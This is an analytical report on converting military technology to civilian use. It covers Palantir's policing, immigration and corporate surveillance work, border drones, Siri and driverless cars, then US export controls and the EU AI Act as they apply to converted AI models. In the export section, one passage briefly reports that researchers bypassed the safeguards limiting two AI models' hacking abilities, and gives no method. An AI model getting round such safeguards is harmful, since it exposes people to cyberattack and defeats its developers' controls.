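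Like the Israeli cybersecurity founders, Palantir carried over its know-how but built a separate product for companies, Foundry, which it introduced in 2016. Foundry uses the same general approach, but its objects may be aircraft parts or hospital beds, and much of the work is cleaning and updating data. Palantir also kept its practice of sending engineers to work beside the customer.

Palantir's move into civilian markets has worked as a business. In the third quarter of 2026, its US commercial revenue passed its US government revenue for the first time (Dina, 2026, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*). Worldwide revenue was $2.313 billion, of which $1.168 billion was commercial, according to *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese report on the results. US commercial revenue was $984 million, up 148 percent in a year, compared with $953 million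 from the US government.

Government revenue grew too, so those figures don't measure conversion only by a shrinking military share. The growth rates imply that US government revenue nearly doubled in a year, from about $490 million. Palantir expects the commercial boom to last and raised its forecast for US commercial growth in 2026 to 143 percent, according to 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). But government revenue is not the same as military revenue, because Palantir's government customers include health services, and a commercial customer may make weapons.

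Revenue also doesn't measure whether the software treats people fairly. The most useful evidence of that comes from Los Angeles, where police used Palantir's software in a program called LASER to draw up lists of "chronic offenders." A person got five points for each of several factors, such as belonging to a gang or being on parole, and one point for every recent contact with police. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who spent long periods observing the department, pointed out in 2017 that a high score could lead to a higher one, because officers looked for people with high scores and each stop added a point.

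In 2019 the police commission's inspector general found that 44 percent of the people in the program had been arrested for a violent crime once or never. The department ended LASER that year. The police chose the scoring rules, but Palantir's software made it practical to collect many weak signs about people in a neighborhood and decide whom to watch, as intelligence analysts do with a suspected network.

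Immigration enforcement uses the software in much the same way. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir a $30 million contract for a system called ImmigrationOS, which helps staff choose people to deport and track their cases. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that ICE was also using a Palantir tool called ELITE, which maps possible targets and gives each address a confidence score. As with an alarm threshold, the score's value depends on how often it is wrong, and no error rate is public.

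Critics, including Amnesty International and some former Palantir employees, argue that the company is helping the government find and deport people without adequate safeguards. They also object to linking records that people gave to different agencies for different reasons. Palantir replies that its customers own the data and decide how to use them, and that its access controls and logs make abuse easier to prevent and detect. Logs can help catch an officer who looks up a former spouse, but they do much less against a use the agency has approved, because the logged searches are the ones the agency wanted.

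Palantir's work in health is harder to criticize for carrying over military habits. In 2023 England's National Health Service (NHS) gave a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to connect hospital data. Hospitals use the system to fill gaps in operating schedules and plan discharges. NHS England credits it with tens of thousands of extra operations, but the hospitals that adopted it early may have been better managed or had more spare capacity, so the claim has the same weakness as the early studies of police equipment. Doctors' groups and privacy campaigners have mainly objected that patients may not trust a company with Palantir's other customers.

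JPMorgan is the clearest case of intelligence methods reaching a private company. The bank had a legitimate problem with fraud, but it treated its own staff much as an intelligence agency treats suspects. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the bank had used Palantir's software to look for employees who might steal from it or leak information. A former Secret Service agent ran the program, which drew on emails, browser histories, phone recordings and location data from company phones. Senior executives became alarmed when they learned that it had monitored them too.

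### A drone radar at the border

US Customs and Border Protection patrols the border with unarmed versions of the Predator B, a drone the Air Force uses for strikes. In 2012 the agency began testing a radar called VADER on these drones. Northrop Grumman had developed it for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to help troops in Afghanistan find people planting roadside bombs. Its software detects vehicles and people on foot, including at night.

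The radar still detected people after it was moved to the Arizona desert. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2013 that it had helped agents detain 1,874 people in about three and a half months. Another 1,962 people it spotted got away, so agents caught only 49 percent of those it detected. An army that spots someone burying a bomb can call in a strike, but a border agent has to reach the person and make an arrest.

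The drone program as a whole looked much worse. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported at the end of 2014 that the drones had flown only 22 percent of the planned hours and had contributed to fewer than 2 percent of apprehensions in the Tucson area. Each flight hour cost $12,255, about five times the agency's own figure of $2,468, which left out costs such as pilots' pay. The agency disputed the findings and argued that the drones also gathered useful information about where people crossed. That may be true, but gathering information is a much vaguer goal than the one the agency had used to justify buying the drones.

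In May 2020 the agency flew one of its Predators over Minneapolis during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. It said that federal law enforcement had asked for live video. The flight was hundreds of miles from the Mexican border and had nothing to do with border crossings. The agency didn't have to rebuild the drone, because the camera it used to follow smugglers could also follow a crowd. This is a simple example of a retained capability, and the agency that held it decided when to use it.

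### The assistant that became Siri

Consumer products have a much better record. In 2003 DARPA began paying the research institute SRI International to lead a project called CALO. About 300 researchers at 25 organizations worked on it for five years, and it cost around $150 million. They wanted to build software that could learn from its user and do tasks such as sorting email, arranging meetings and preparing documents for those meetings. The Pentagon hoped the software would help commanders cope with too much information.

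SRI formed a company in 2007 to make a consumer version, Siri. It launched an iPhone app in February 2010, and Apple bought the company two months later. Apple included Siri in the iPhone 4S in 2011, which introduced millions of people to talking with a computer.

Most of CALO did not go into Siri. CALO was supposed to learn from a person's files and meetings over months, while the first Siri did a smaller job quickly. When a user asked for a table at a restaurant, Siri worked out the request and passed it to an online booking service. Siri's founders took the idea of an assistant that completes tasks, and some of the methods, from CALO, but they chose the tasks and built the connections to civilian services themselves. Meanwhile, DARPA put some of CALO's learning software into an Army command system.

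In 2019 the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors listened to recordings of Siri users, some made by accident, and in 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a privacy lawsuit. There is no sign that these privacy problems had anything to do with the Pentagon. Amazon and Google also had people listen to recordings from their assistants, neither of which came out of CALO.

### The driverless-car races

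DARPA also sponsored the races that brought together many of the people who later built commercial self-driving cars. Congress wanted a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles to operate without drivers by 2015. In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. The best vehicle traveled just over seven miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford's Stanley finished in just under seven hours to win the prize, which had risen to $2 million. In 2007, Carnegie Mellon won the third race, held in a mock town on a closed air base.

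Google started its self-driving project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team. The project became Waymo. Veterans of the races also helped found Aurora, Nuro and other companies. The spinning laser sensor that most of the 2007 finishers used came from a competitor in the earlier races and became standard equipment in the young industry.

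These teams brought people, methods and a sensor into civilian work, but they had never built a military vehicle. They were mainly university researchers and hobbyists racing modified civilian cars. They were also able to move beyond the race conditions, as civilian driving required. Neither the desert course nor the mock town had pedestrians. DARPA supplied the desert route as a list of coordinates, and the mock town had moving traffic but no working traffic lights. Recognizing a child behind a parked van was a new problem, and solving it took most of the money. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, fifteen years after Stanley's win.

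The benefits appear to be large. A 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles found that Waymo's cars had about 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Waymo employees ran the study, but it used crash reports that companies must file with the government, and the difference is too large for small choices in the method to explain.

For its self-driving program, Uber recruited about 40 people from a Carnegie Mellon robotics center that had done a lot of military work. In 2018, one of the program's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. This resembles Grumman's mistake with the bus, where engineers also missed an ordinary hazard. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking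 while its own system was driving, and had cut the number of safety operators in each car from two to one. Pressure to launch quickly explains those two decisions at least as well as the team's military experience does.

### Buyers and tasks

The cases can be sorted by who bought the product and how close the new task was to the old one.

| Case | Civilian buyer | Civilian task | Similarity to the military task | What carried over |
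|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus equipment | Police | Raids, patrols, crowd control | High | The equipment itself, unchanged |
| Palantir in Los Angeles | Police | Choosing people to watch | High | Linking records about people |
| VADER and border drones | Border agency | Finding people on foot | High | Aircraft, sensor and detection software |
| Palantir at the NHS | Public health service | Scheduling operations | Low | Data model, access controls |
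| Palantir at JPMorgan | Company | Finding disloyal staff | High | Linking records about people |
| Siri | Consumers | Bookings and reminders | Low | Researchers and some methods |
| Race teams | Car companies, then the public | Driving in traffic | Moderate | Researchers, methods and a sensor |

Military functions survive most where the civilian task resembles the military one. Police and border agencies mostly kept them, while consumers mostly got something new. JPMorgan is the most informative case because the buyer was clearly civilian but the task resembled military work. The bank wanted to find hidden enemies among its staff, and it got a tool that worked much like the one for intelligence agencies. The NHS bought from the same company for a different purpose and got a scheduling system.

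Seven cases can't establish this as a rule, particularly since they are well known and a researcher has to judge the similarity after knowing the outcome. The technology also moved to civilian use at different stages. The police and the border agency bought finished military products, while Siri and the driverless cars grew out of research that had never become a weapon. Siri and the driverless cars may have kept less of the military function because the research had less of it to begin with.

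GPS helps to separate the two explanations, because it was a finished military system and still became a great consumer success. It kept its main function, since hikers and soldiers both need to know where they are. A military function can therefore be exactly what civilian customers want. It becomes dangerous when it acts on people other than the customer, as it did with those on the list in Los Angeles, who had not bought the system and could not switch it off.

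## Legal analysis: export controls on converted models and staff

An American company may need a US government license to sell a converted military model to a foreign customer, or to let a foreign engineer work on the model in Texas. Whether it needs one depends mainly on which of two lists covers the model.

### The two lists

The State Department maintains the US Munitions List of weapons, military equipment, and related software and know-how. An item on this list is called a defense article. The department's authority comes from the Arms Export Control Act, according to its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022). A company needs a license to export a defense article to nearly any country, with exemptions for a few close allies.

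The Commerce Department runs a second list, which covers both dual-use goods, such as thermal cameras, and some military equipment that officials consider less sensitive. For example, a military aircraft that matches none of the State Department's entries comes under Commerce, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A product may need a Commerce license for one country or buyer but not another. A product on neither list can usually be exported freely, except to a banned buyer or for a prohibited use.

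Both departments also control what people may share. The State Department's rules define technical data as the information needed to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defense article, including related software. The definition excludes general scientific principles and public information. An engineer can therefore explain to anyone how neural networks learn, but probably can't explain to a foreign visitor how a particular targeting model identifies camouflaged tanks.

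A defense service is assistance to a foreign person involving a defense article, such as training, repairs or advice on using it. Providing this assistance can be an offense even if the provider shares no files.

Revealing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's country. Green-card holders and refugees don't count as foreign for this purpose. For everyone else, the Commerce Department considers only the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department considers every citizenship the person has ever held. If an engineer was born a Chinese citizen and is now Canadian, Commerce treats the engineer as Canadian, but the State Department treats showing the engineer a defense article's design as an export to China as well.

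A company that doesn't know which list applies can file a commodity jurisdiction request describing the product, how it was developed and who paid for it. The State Department decides after consulting the Defense and Commerce Departments. If it decides that Commerce has authority, the product is no longer a defense article unless a later decision or a change to the list reverses this.

### "Specially designed"

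Many entries on the munitions list cover an item only if someone "specially designed" it for a military purpose. eCFR's *Specially designed* sets out a two-step test for this. An item meets the first step if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for a function on the list, or if it is a part or software for use with a defense article.

The second step releases some parts and software. Screws and other minor hardware are released, as is anything the State Department has already assigned to Commerce. A part is also released if it does the same job as one in an ordinary product and has an equivalent form and fit. The step also releases a part or program if its developers knew it would work with both listed and unlisted products, or made it for general use with no particular product in mind.

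Suppose a company writes a program that keeps a drone's camera pointed at a moving object, and sells it for use in a listed military drone. The first step catches the program, but the second releases it if the company knew during development that film crews would also use it on ordinary drones. The company has to prove this with documents from the time, such as contracts, marketing plans or patent applications.

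This rule favors start-ups that planned civilian sales from the beginning and kept the slides that show it. A company that looked for civilian customers only after losing a military contract can't satisfy the rule by writing a plan afterwards. The decisive evidence may therefore date from years before the conversion.

### Why a civilian buyer is not enough

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* states that the intended use of an item after export, military or civilian, is not by itself a factor in whether the State Department's controls apply. Night-vision goggles with a certain advanced image tube are on the munitions list even if the buyer is a biologist who studies bats, because a thief or a second owner could use them in combat. The buyer's identity does matter when officials decide whether to grant the license.

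The munitions list has a rule for conversion, but it covers explosives and related materials. When a manufacturer turns a controlled substance into an uncontrolled product, the product leaves the list if nobody can easily recover the substance by dissolving, melting or sieving it. The regulation gives the example of beryllium powder, which is usually free of control once it is set into a hardened plastic but remains controlled when mixed with dry silica powder, presumably because someone could separate the two.

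A similar test would suit AI models well. A military ability that comes back after brief retraining, as the laboratory experiments found, is more like the dry mixture than the hardened plastic. The entries for drones, radar and imaging contain no such test, so a company with a converted model has to argue from general definitions written for equipment.

### Encryption

Other general-purpose technologies have moved from one export control list to another. The government long treated strong encryption as a munition, which became a problem in the 1990s when software companies wanted it for email and online payments. The State Department usually let them export only a weak form with 40-bit keys. An attacker trying every possible key would have to test at most 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used a network of ordinary workstations to break a test message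 encrypted with a 40-bit key in about three and a half hours.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list at the end of 1996, but exports remained restricted. For the next two years, companies could generally export products with 56-bit keys only if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. Commerce did not drop most limits on key length for retail products until January 2000.

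By then the controls were visibly failing. Foreign companies sold strong encryption, and supporters of the email program PGP had published its source code as a book, because the rules didn't cover printed books. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) cites the decades-long encryption debate as one that ended in liberalization.

Encryption made for military or intelligence use has remained on the munitions list, so a bank and an army can use the same published cipher in products on different lists. This division probably works because the army's equipment differs from the bank's in other ways, such as its keys, hardware and certification. A retrained targeting model, by contrast, may keep the original's structure, size and most of its weights.

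### Satellites

Commercial communications satellites went the other way, from civilian to military export controls. By 1996 the Clinton administration had put them under the Commerce Department's controls. In February of that year, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral crashed just after liftoff. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American satellite maker, helped investigate the accident. Congress feared that their advice would also improve China's missiles and moved commercial satellites to the munitions list, effective March 1999.

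Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million to settle the case. In 2003, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million over similar help with Chinese launches. The government alleged that engineers at Loral and Hughes had provided defense services without a license, although the satellites were civilian.

The stricter rules gave European manufacturers a selling point. Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites with no parts on the US munitions list, which customers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets. It dropped the line in 2013, after the State Department found that an American supplier, Aeroflex, had wrongly exported controlled components. Aeroflex paid $8 million for the violations.

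Estimates of what the rules cost American companies differ widely. The Commerce Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory surveyed about 200 space companies in 2007. The companies attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or nearly $600 million a year, to the State Department's rules. They also spent an average of $49 million a year on compliance, which weighed most heavily on small suppliers. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year, more than three times the survey's annual figure.

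Both numbers came from interested parties. A company can't know for certain why a foreign customer chose someone else, and it is easier to blame regulation than its own price. Estimates based on market share can't easily separate the effect of the rules from other causes. The American share of the satellite market fell sharply after the mid-1990s, but the telecom crash of 2000 cut orders, European manufacturers improved, and a few large contracts can change the share in any one year. Defenders of the rules could also point out that no sales figure includes the value of missile know-how that stayed in the United States.

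The rules clearly cost American companies some business, and $600 million a year is more believable than $2 billion because it at least rests on sales that companies could name. Congress was persuaded enough to let the president loosen the rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control in 2014. Exports to China remained banned. The industry's later record can't settle how much business the rules had cost, because SpaceX soon transformed the industry by launching thousands of its own satellites.

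### Military AI on the munitions list

The munitions list controls AI mainly by naming what a system can do. These entries from the eCFR's 2026 text could cover a converted product:

| Military function on the list | Possible civilian use |
|---|---|
| Imaging in several spectral bands that automatically identifies military or intelligence targets | Surveying land from the air |
| Radar that recognizes a target by its structure, such as a tank or a car, at a resolution finer than 0.3 meters | Monitoring traffic |
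| Drone flight control that changes course by itself to reduce the risk from hostile threats | Flying near moving obstacles |
| Drone control that lets a swarm avoid collisions, fly in formation and adapt to changes in real time | Searching for missing people |
| Control systems for crewless vessels that avoid hazards and follow navigation rules | Driverless ferries |

None of these entries requires proof that a developer specially designed the system for military use. The vessel entry is very broad, since every driverless ferry needs to avoid hazards and follow navigation rules. The swarm entry could also cover some civilian systems, such as a rescue swarm that reorganizes itself when the wind changes, though it may not cover a light show in which each drone follows a fixed path.

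Other entries depend on the intended customer. One covers surveillance and target-detection systems specially designed for a "military end user," a term that includes national police and intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. The entry does not cover a system if its developers knew that civilians would use it too. A company that classifies its own product therefore needs records from the time of development, as with the drone camera program.

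Funding can also affect whether a system is on the list. If the Pentagon pays for a new infrared imaging system under a contract from October 12, 2017 onward, the system is on the list while it is in development, unless the contract identifies it as being for both civil and military use. A start-up that asks for this wording before signing may therefore avoid years of licensing.

Classified training data would make conversion much harder. One entry on the munitions list covers any part of an imaging or guidance system that contains classified software or that a company is developing with classified information. A vision model trained on secret drone footage would probably fall under this entry, even if the company later wanted to use it to inspect roofs. Khlaaf and colleagues add that the list may already cover some of the data used to train military AI.

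The list also changes. In January 2025 the U.S. Department of State (2025) added items it thought needed control and removed others it thought no longer did, so a company that checked its product three years ago may need to check again.

### The rule on model weights

The Commerce Department briefly had a rule that named model weights directly, the AI Diffusion Rule. The department published it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, to control exports of advanced chips and some AI models. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains that the rule covered models whose weights were not public and whose training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a license to send the weights to any country. Officials would normally have approved licenses for 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and denied those for other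 countries.

The threshold was far above anything a drone carries. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

This is about one-sixteenth of the threshold, and a detector small enough to run on a drone would need far less. The rule was meant for the most powerful general models, so it would have covered almost none of the military models a small company might convert.

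The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned companies that rent out computing power that if a foreign customer was training a model above the threshold, there was a substantial risk the weights would leave the country "due to their digital nature." The computing company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the rule had "never been enforced." Commerce formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026, including the entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*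 (2026) reports. The replacement focuses on chips and restricts exports to foreign data centers that give companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries remote access to large amounts of computing power.

Commerce can still control a model without a published rule. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use the company's Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Officials were reacting to reports that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later Commerce exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff for one of the models, and on June 30 it lifted all the restrictions, according to *Trump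 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no source code or technology was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if Commerce already had it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

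In late 2026, no entry on Commerce's list covers model weights as such. Other entries may still apply to software for a camera or drone, the munitions list covers military versions, and another letter could arrive at any time. A company can therefore comply with every published rule and still suddenly lose its foreign customers, which makes planning difficult.

### Europe and the Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 countries on which military and dual-use goods to control. Each member puts the agreed control lists into its own law. In the EU, Regulation 2021/821 does this for dual-use goods, while national governments license exports of military goods.

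Both Wassenaar and the EU regulation cover software but exclude software that is "generally available to the public," according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*. Neither explicitly listed advanced AI models when the think tank examined them. A converted model that its owner has posted for public download would probably fall outside the dual-use rules, while a private one could fall under an entry for the equipment it operates.

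European authorities can also require a license for an unlisted product, for instance if it would have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. They have a similar power over tools designed for covert surveillance of people, if the buyer may use them for repression or serious human rights violations. This provision would help control exports of a converted intelligence product, but only if the customer is outside the EU.

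The EU regulation has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as an export to that person's country. It does restrict some technical help to visitors from outside the EU, mainly when there is a risk of weapons or military use. A German company can therefore usually put an Indian engineer on a dual-use project in Munich with less paperwork than an American company would need in Texas.

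### Three Americans in the United Arab Emirates

The best-known recent case about staff involved hacking rather than AI. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke had worked for US intelligence agencies or the military, and then for an American company licensed to provide cyber services to the United Arab Emirates. Around the start of 2016 they left to become senior managers at an Emirati competitor, which news reports identified as DarkMatter.

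According to the Justice Department, the three men helped the company build two systems that could break into a smartphone without its owner clicking on anything. The company used these systems to hack for the Emirati government. Prosecutors said the men had heard several times that this work was a defense service and that they needed a State Department license, but they continued without one until 2019. They also obtained controlled information from their former American employer.

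In September 2021 prosecutors charged Baier, Adams and Gericke with conspiring to break arms export laws and to commit computer hacking and fraud. The men admitted the facts and agreed to pay $1,685,000 in total: $750,000 from Baier, $600,000 from Adams and $335,000 from Gericke. They also accepted a lifetime ban on US security clearances and limits on future work. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if the men kept to the terms for three years.

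The men avoided prison, and critics could reasonably call the penalty light for several years of well-paid work. Still, the case shows that export law can apply to skills even when nobody ships a product. An American who teaches a foreign army to train a targeting model could face the same charge, even if the army supplies the computers, the data and the original model.

The law is less clear for an engineer who takes a civilian job, because a method developed for a particular weapon may still be technical data.

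### A worked example

Suppose the Army paid an American company in 2023 to train a model to find military vehicles in infrared drone video. The company retrains the model to spot overheated joints and cracked insulators on power lines, and a Chilean electricity company wants to buy it. The engineer who will maintain it works in Texas, was born a Chinese citizen and is now Canadian.

The company should begin with the old contract. If the Army's contract named only a military use, the original system was probably on the munitions list, at least during development. The model would then have been on the list too, as software directly related to the system. If the contract named both military and civilian uses, and the company's early plans mentioned civilian customers, the company has a good argument that the system was never on the list, as long as no other entry covers what the system can do.

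The next question is whether retraining changed the model's export-control status, and the Chilean company's peaceful purpose doesn't settle that. If the new model can no longer recognize military vehicles, the company can argue that it lacks the listed function, but the argument is much weaker if a few hours of further training would restore that function. The company would be in its strongest position if it had started again from a civilian base model, because the new model would then not be derived from a military one.

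Since the answer is uncertain, the company files a commodity jurisdiction request with its contract, design records and test results. It should keep the weights away from the Chilean buyer and the engineer until it gets a reply. The two possible outcomes are very different:

| | The model stays on the munitions list | Commerce has authority, and no entry fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to Chile | Needs a State Department license | Usually needs no license |
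| Engineer in Texas | Needs a license, and Chinese citizenship counts | Usually needs no license, and only Canadian citizenship counts |
| Training and repairs for the buyer | A defense service, which needs approval | Usually needs no license |
| Resale to another country | Needs State Department approval | Usually free, except to banned buyers or uses |

In the first case, the engineer may be the biggest obstacle. The State Department normally refuses exports to China, so the company might find it easier to give the job to someone else. It would also have to keep the engineer from opening its files.

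In the second case, the company still has to check whether the equipment needs a license. Thermal cameras have their own entries on Commerce's list, so the camera may need one even though the model does not. The drone may be simpler to export. Miller & Chevalier report that in January 2026 Commerce eased controls on some civil drones that can fly for less than an hour.

The decision also covers only the product that the company described. If the Chilean army later asked for help getting the model to recognize tanks, the engineer's assistance could be a defense service. An update that added automatic tracking of people might need a new review. Because a model can change every month, these questions may come up more often than they do for physical products, which rarely change this much after delivery.

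### Whether controls on models can work

Critics argue that export controls can't work for models because people can copy them so easily. Customs officers can't stop an encrypted download the way they can stop a crate. Once a copy is abroad, the US government can enforce the license terms only against people it can find and punish.

Military and civilian models are also hard to tell apart. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that general models are easy to switch between civilian and military uses, which makes it hard for one country to judge what another intends. For example, a model that helps with medical diagnoses could also help triage wounded soldiers. The problem is smaller for GPS because the Pentagon encrypts its military signal, so the munitions list can single out receivers built to decrypt it. A neural network that detects both trucks and tanks has no comparable barrier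 between the two functions.

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that controlling weights is futile even if nobody leaks them, because an attacker can extract training data or imitate a model by studying its answers. They would rather control the data and keep military systems separate from commercial models. Their argument is more convincing for a commercial model that anyone can query millions of times than for a targeting model that outsiders can't query because it runs on a closed network.

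The usual reply is that licenses bind companies and their staff even if they can't bind files. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, admitted in 2025 to 61 violations involving a Chinese military university and faced combined penalties of $140 million. Software is as easy to copy as a model, but the government could punish Cadence through its executives, bank accounts and American customers. Anthropic switched off two of its most important products on the day it received Commerce's letter. A legitimate company that wants to sell to power utilities is likely to obey too.

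A copied model is also less useful without help from the people who built it, as was true of Livermore's technology in the 1990s. Rules on defense services can cut off that help long after the model's weights have leaked. These rules should therefore remain effective longer than rules on weights, although AI is making it easier to work without human experts.

Much of the disagreement is about what the controls are for. They are unlikely to keep a model from a foreign intelligence service determined to steal it, and they do nothing about models developed abroad. But they have a good chance of stopping an American company from openly selling and maintaining a military model for a hostile army. The prosecutions only partly support this last claim, because they show how the government treats the violators it catches but not how many it misses.

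Strict controls can also drive away harmless business, as satellite makers complained. The Chilean company won't wait months for a license if a European or Chinese supplier can deliver next week. A rule like the one for explosives would help by lifting controls on models whose military abilities are gone while keeping controls on those whose abilities are only hidden. It would first require agreement on how much retraining counts as easy recovery.

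Even a perfect export rule would not cover many conversions. If the buyer were a utility in Ohio and the engineer were American, the company could usually sell the retrained model without approval from either department. If the sale did need a license, officials would examine the risk to national security and would not check whether the model overlooks cracked insulators.

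## Legal analysis: civilian AI rules at the point of conversion

Civilian regulators are responsible for judging whether a converted model works safely in its new use. The European Union has a general law for this, the AI Act, which has applied in stages since February 2025. The United States has no federal equivalent, so converted systems there fall under separate rules on agencies' use of AI, contracts, secrecy and surplus property.

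### What the EU law leaves out

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold, supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." Under Recital 24, part of the law's explanatory preamble, the Act applies if someone uses a military system for a civilian, humanitarian or policing purpose, even temporarily, and that user should make sure the system complies. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes has to comply from the start.

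The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add that the user must verify compliance before the civilian use begins. They also explain that the exclusion depends on the purpose of the work, regardless of who does it. The Act therefore exempts a private company that gathers intelligence for a spy agency but covers soldiers who use a targeting system to look for flood victims.

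This approach goes back to the negotiations, when a draft quoted by ECNL (2022), a European nonprofit law center, would have covered military systems used for non-military purposes. ECNL complained that the draft left unclear what would happen to systems that companies develop on their own initiative and then offer to governments. The final text partly answers this, because its coverage depends on how a system is sold and used, regardless of who ordered it.

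The boundary of "national security" is still uncertain. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, points out that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act does cover. A sensor that guards a railway station against saboteurs and vandals arguably serves both purposes, in which case the Act would apply.

### High-risk duties and their dates

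Most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses such as policing, border control, hiring and emergency dispatch. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, think a repurposed military system would probably be high-risk. That is likely for a surveillance tool repurposed for police use, but a program that schedules truck repairs could easily fall outside that category.

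The Act calls the company or agency responsible for supplying a system its provider. The provider of a high-risk system must:

- identify the system's risks and reduce them
- use training data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and describe where they came from and how people labeled them
- keep technical documents and logs
- design the system so that a person can oversee it and stop it
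- test its accuracy and security, and monitor it after release

Before release, the provider must also assess whether the system meets these requirements. For most of the listed uses, including emergency dispatch, it does this without an outside inspector.

None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A company that converts a military system before the applicable date doesn't have to document its training data as a high-risk provider would, but it must still avoid practices that the Act bans, such as indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet for a recognition database.

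High-risk systems already in use by those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. It is unclear whether years of military service count as earlier use. They probably shouldn't, because the Act defines putting a system into service in terms of its intended purpose, and a civilian task is a new purpose. But a company with a military system from 2025 would have good reason to argue that they do.

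The seller's description can also determine whether a system is high-risk. Under the 2026 amendment, AI performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. If the company with the power-line model sold it to a European utility to prevent fires, the model could be high-risk, but the same weights sold as a cheaper way to plan maintenance probably wouldn't be. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), however, a provider can't escape the category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its sales material.

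### A military system in a flood

Suppose an army has a system that finds and follows people and vehicles in drone video. If the army lends it to a civilian rescue service for a week during a river flood in 2028, the military exclusion no longer applies, because the purpose is humanitarian.

The rescue service's duties depend on what it uses the system for. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a system that recommends where to send wildfire crews as high-risk even if people make the final decision, so one that recommends where to send boats should be too. The guidelines place a system that only identifies flood-prone areas outside the high-risk category. A system that shows a commander where casualties are falls within the category but qualifies for an exemption, because the Commission regards the display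 as factual information that people will then evaluate.

It is doubtful that the exemption covers a military detector. The Commission's example is a system that combines reports from rescuers, drones and sensors, whereas the army's system classifies what is and isn't a person. Each dot on its map is a prediction that passed an alarm threshold. A detector trained mostly on soldiers walking or driving might miss a child lying on a roof, and the commander couldn't correct the mistake by studying the map because the child wouldn't be on it.

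A flood may leave a rescue service no time to assess an AI system before using it. The EU AI Act (2024) lets civil protection authorities start using a high-risk system when there is a specific and imminent threat to life, and request authorization during or after the use. Recital 130 explains that quick access to new technology can be crucial for health and safety. But a regulator may grant the authorization only if the system meets the high-risk requirements. If the regulator refuses, the rescue service must stop using the system and discard its results.

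### Who documents secret training data

If the system is high-risk, the rescue service has to describe training data it has never seen. A recital can't create a legal duty by itself, but Article 25 of the EU AI Act supports the same conclusion, because anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. Testing the detector on new flood footage would not be enough, because the Act's rules for trained models cover the training data as well as the test data.

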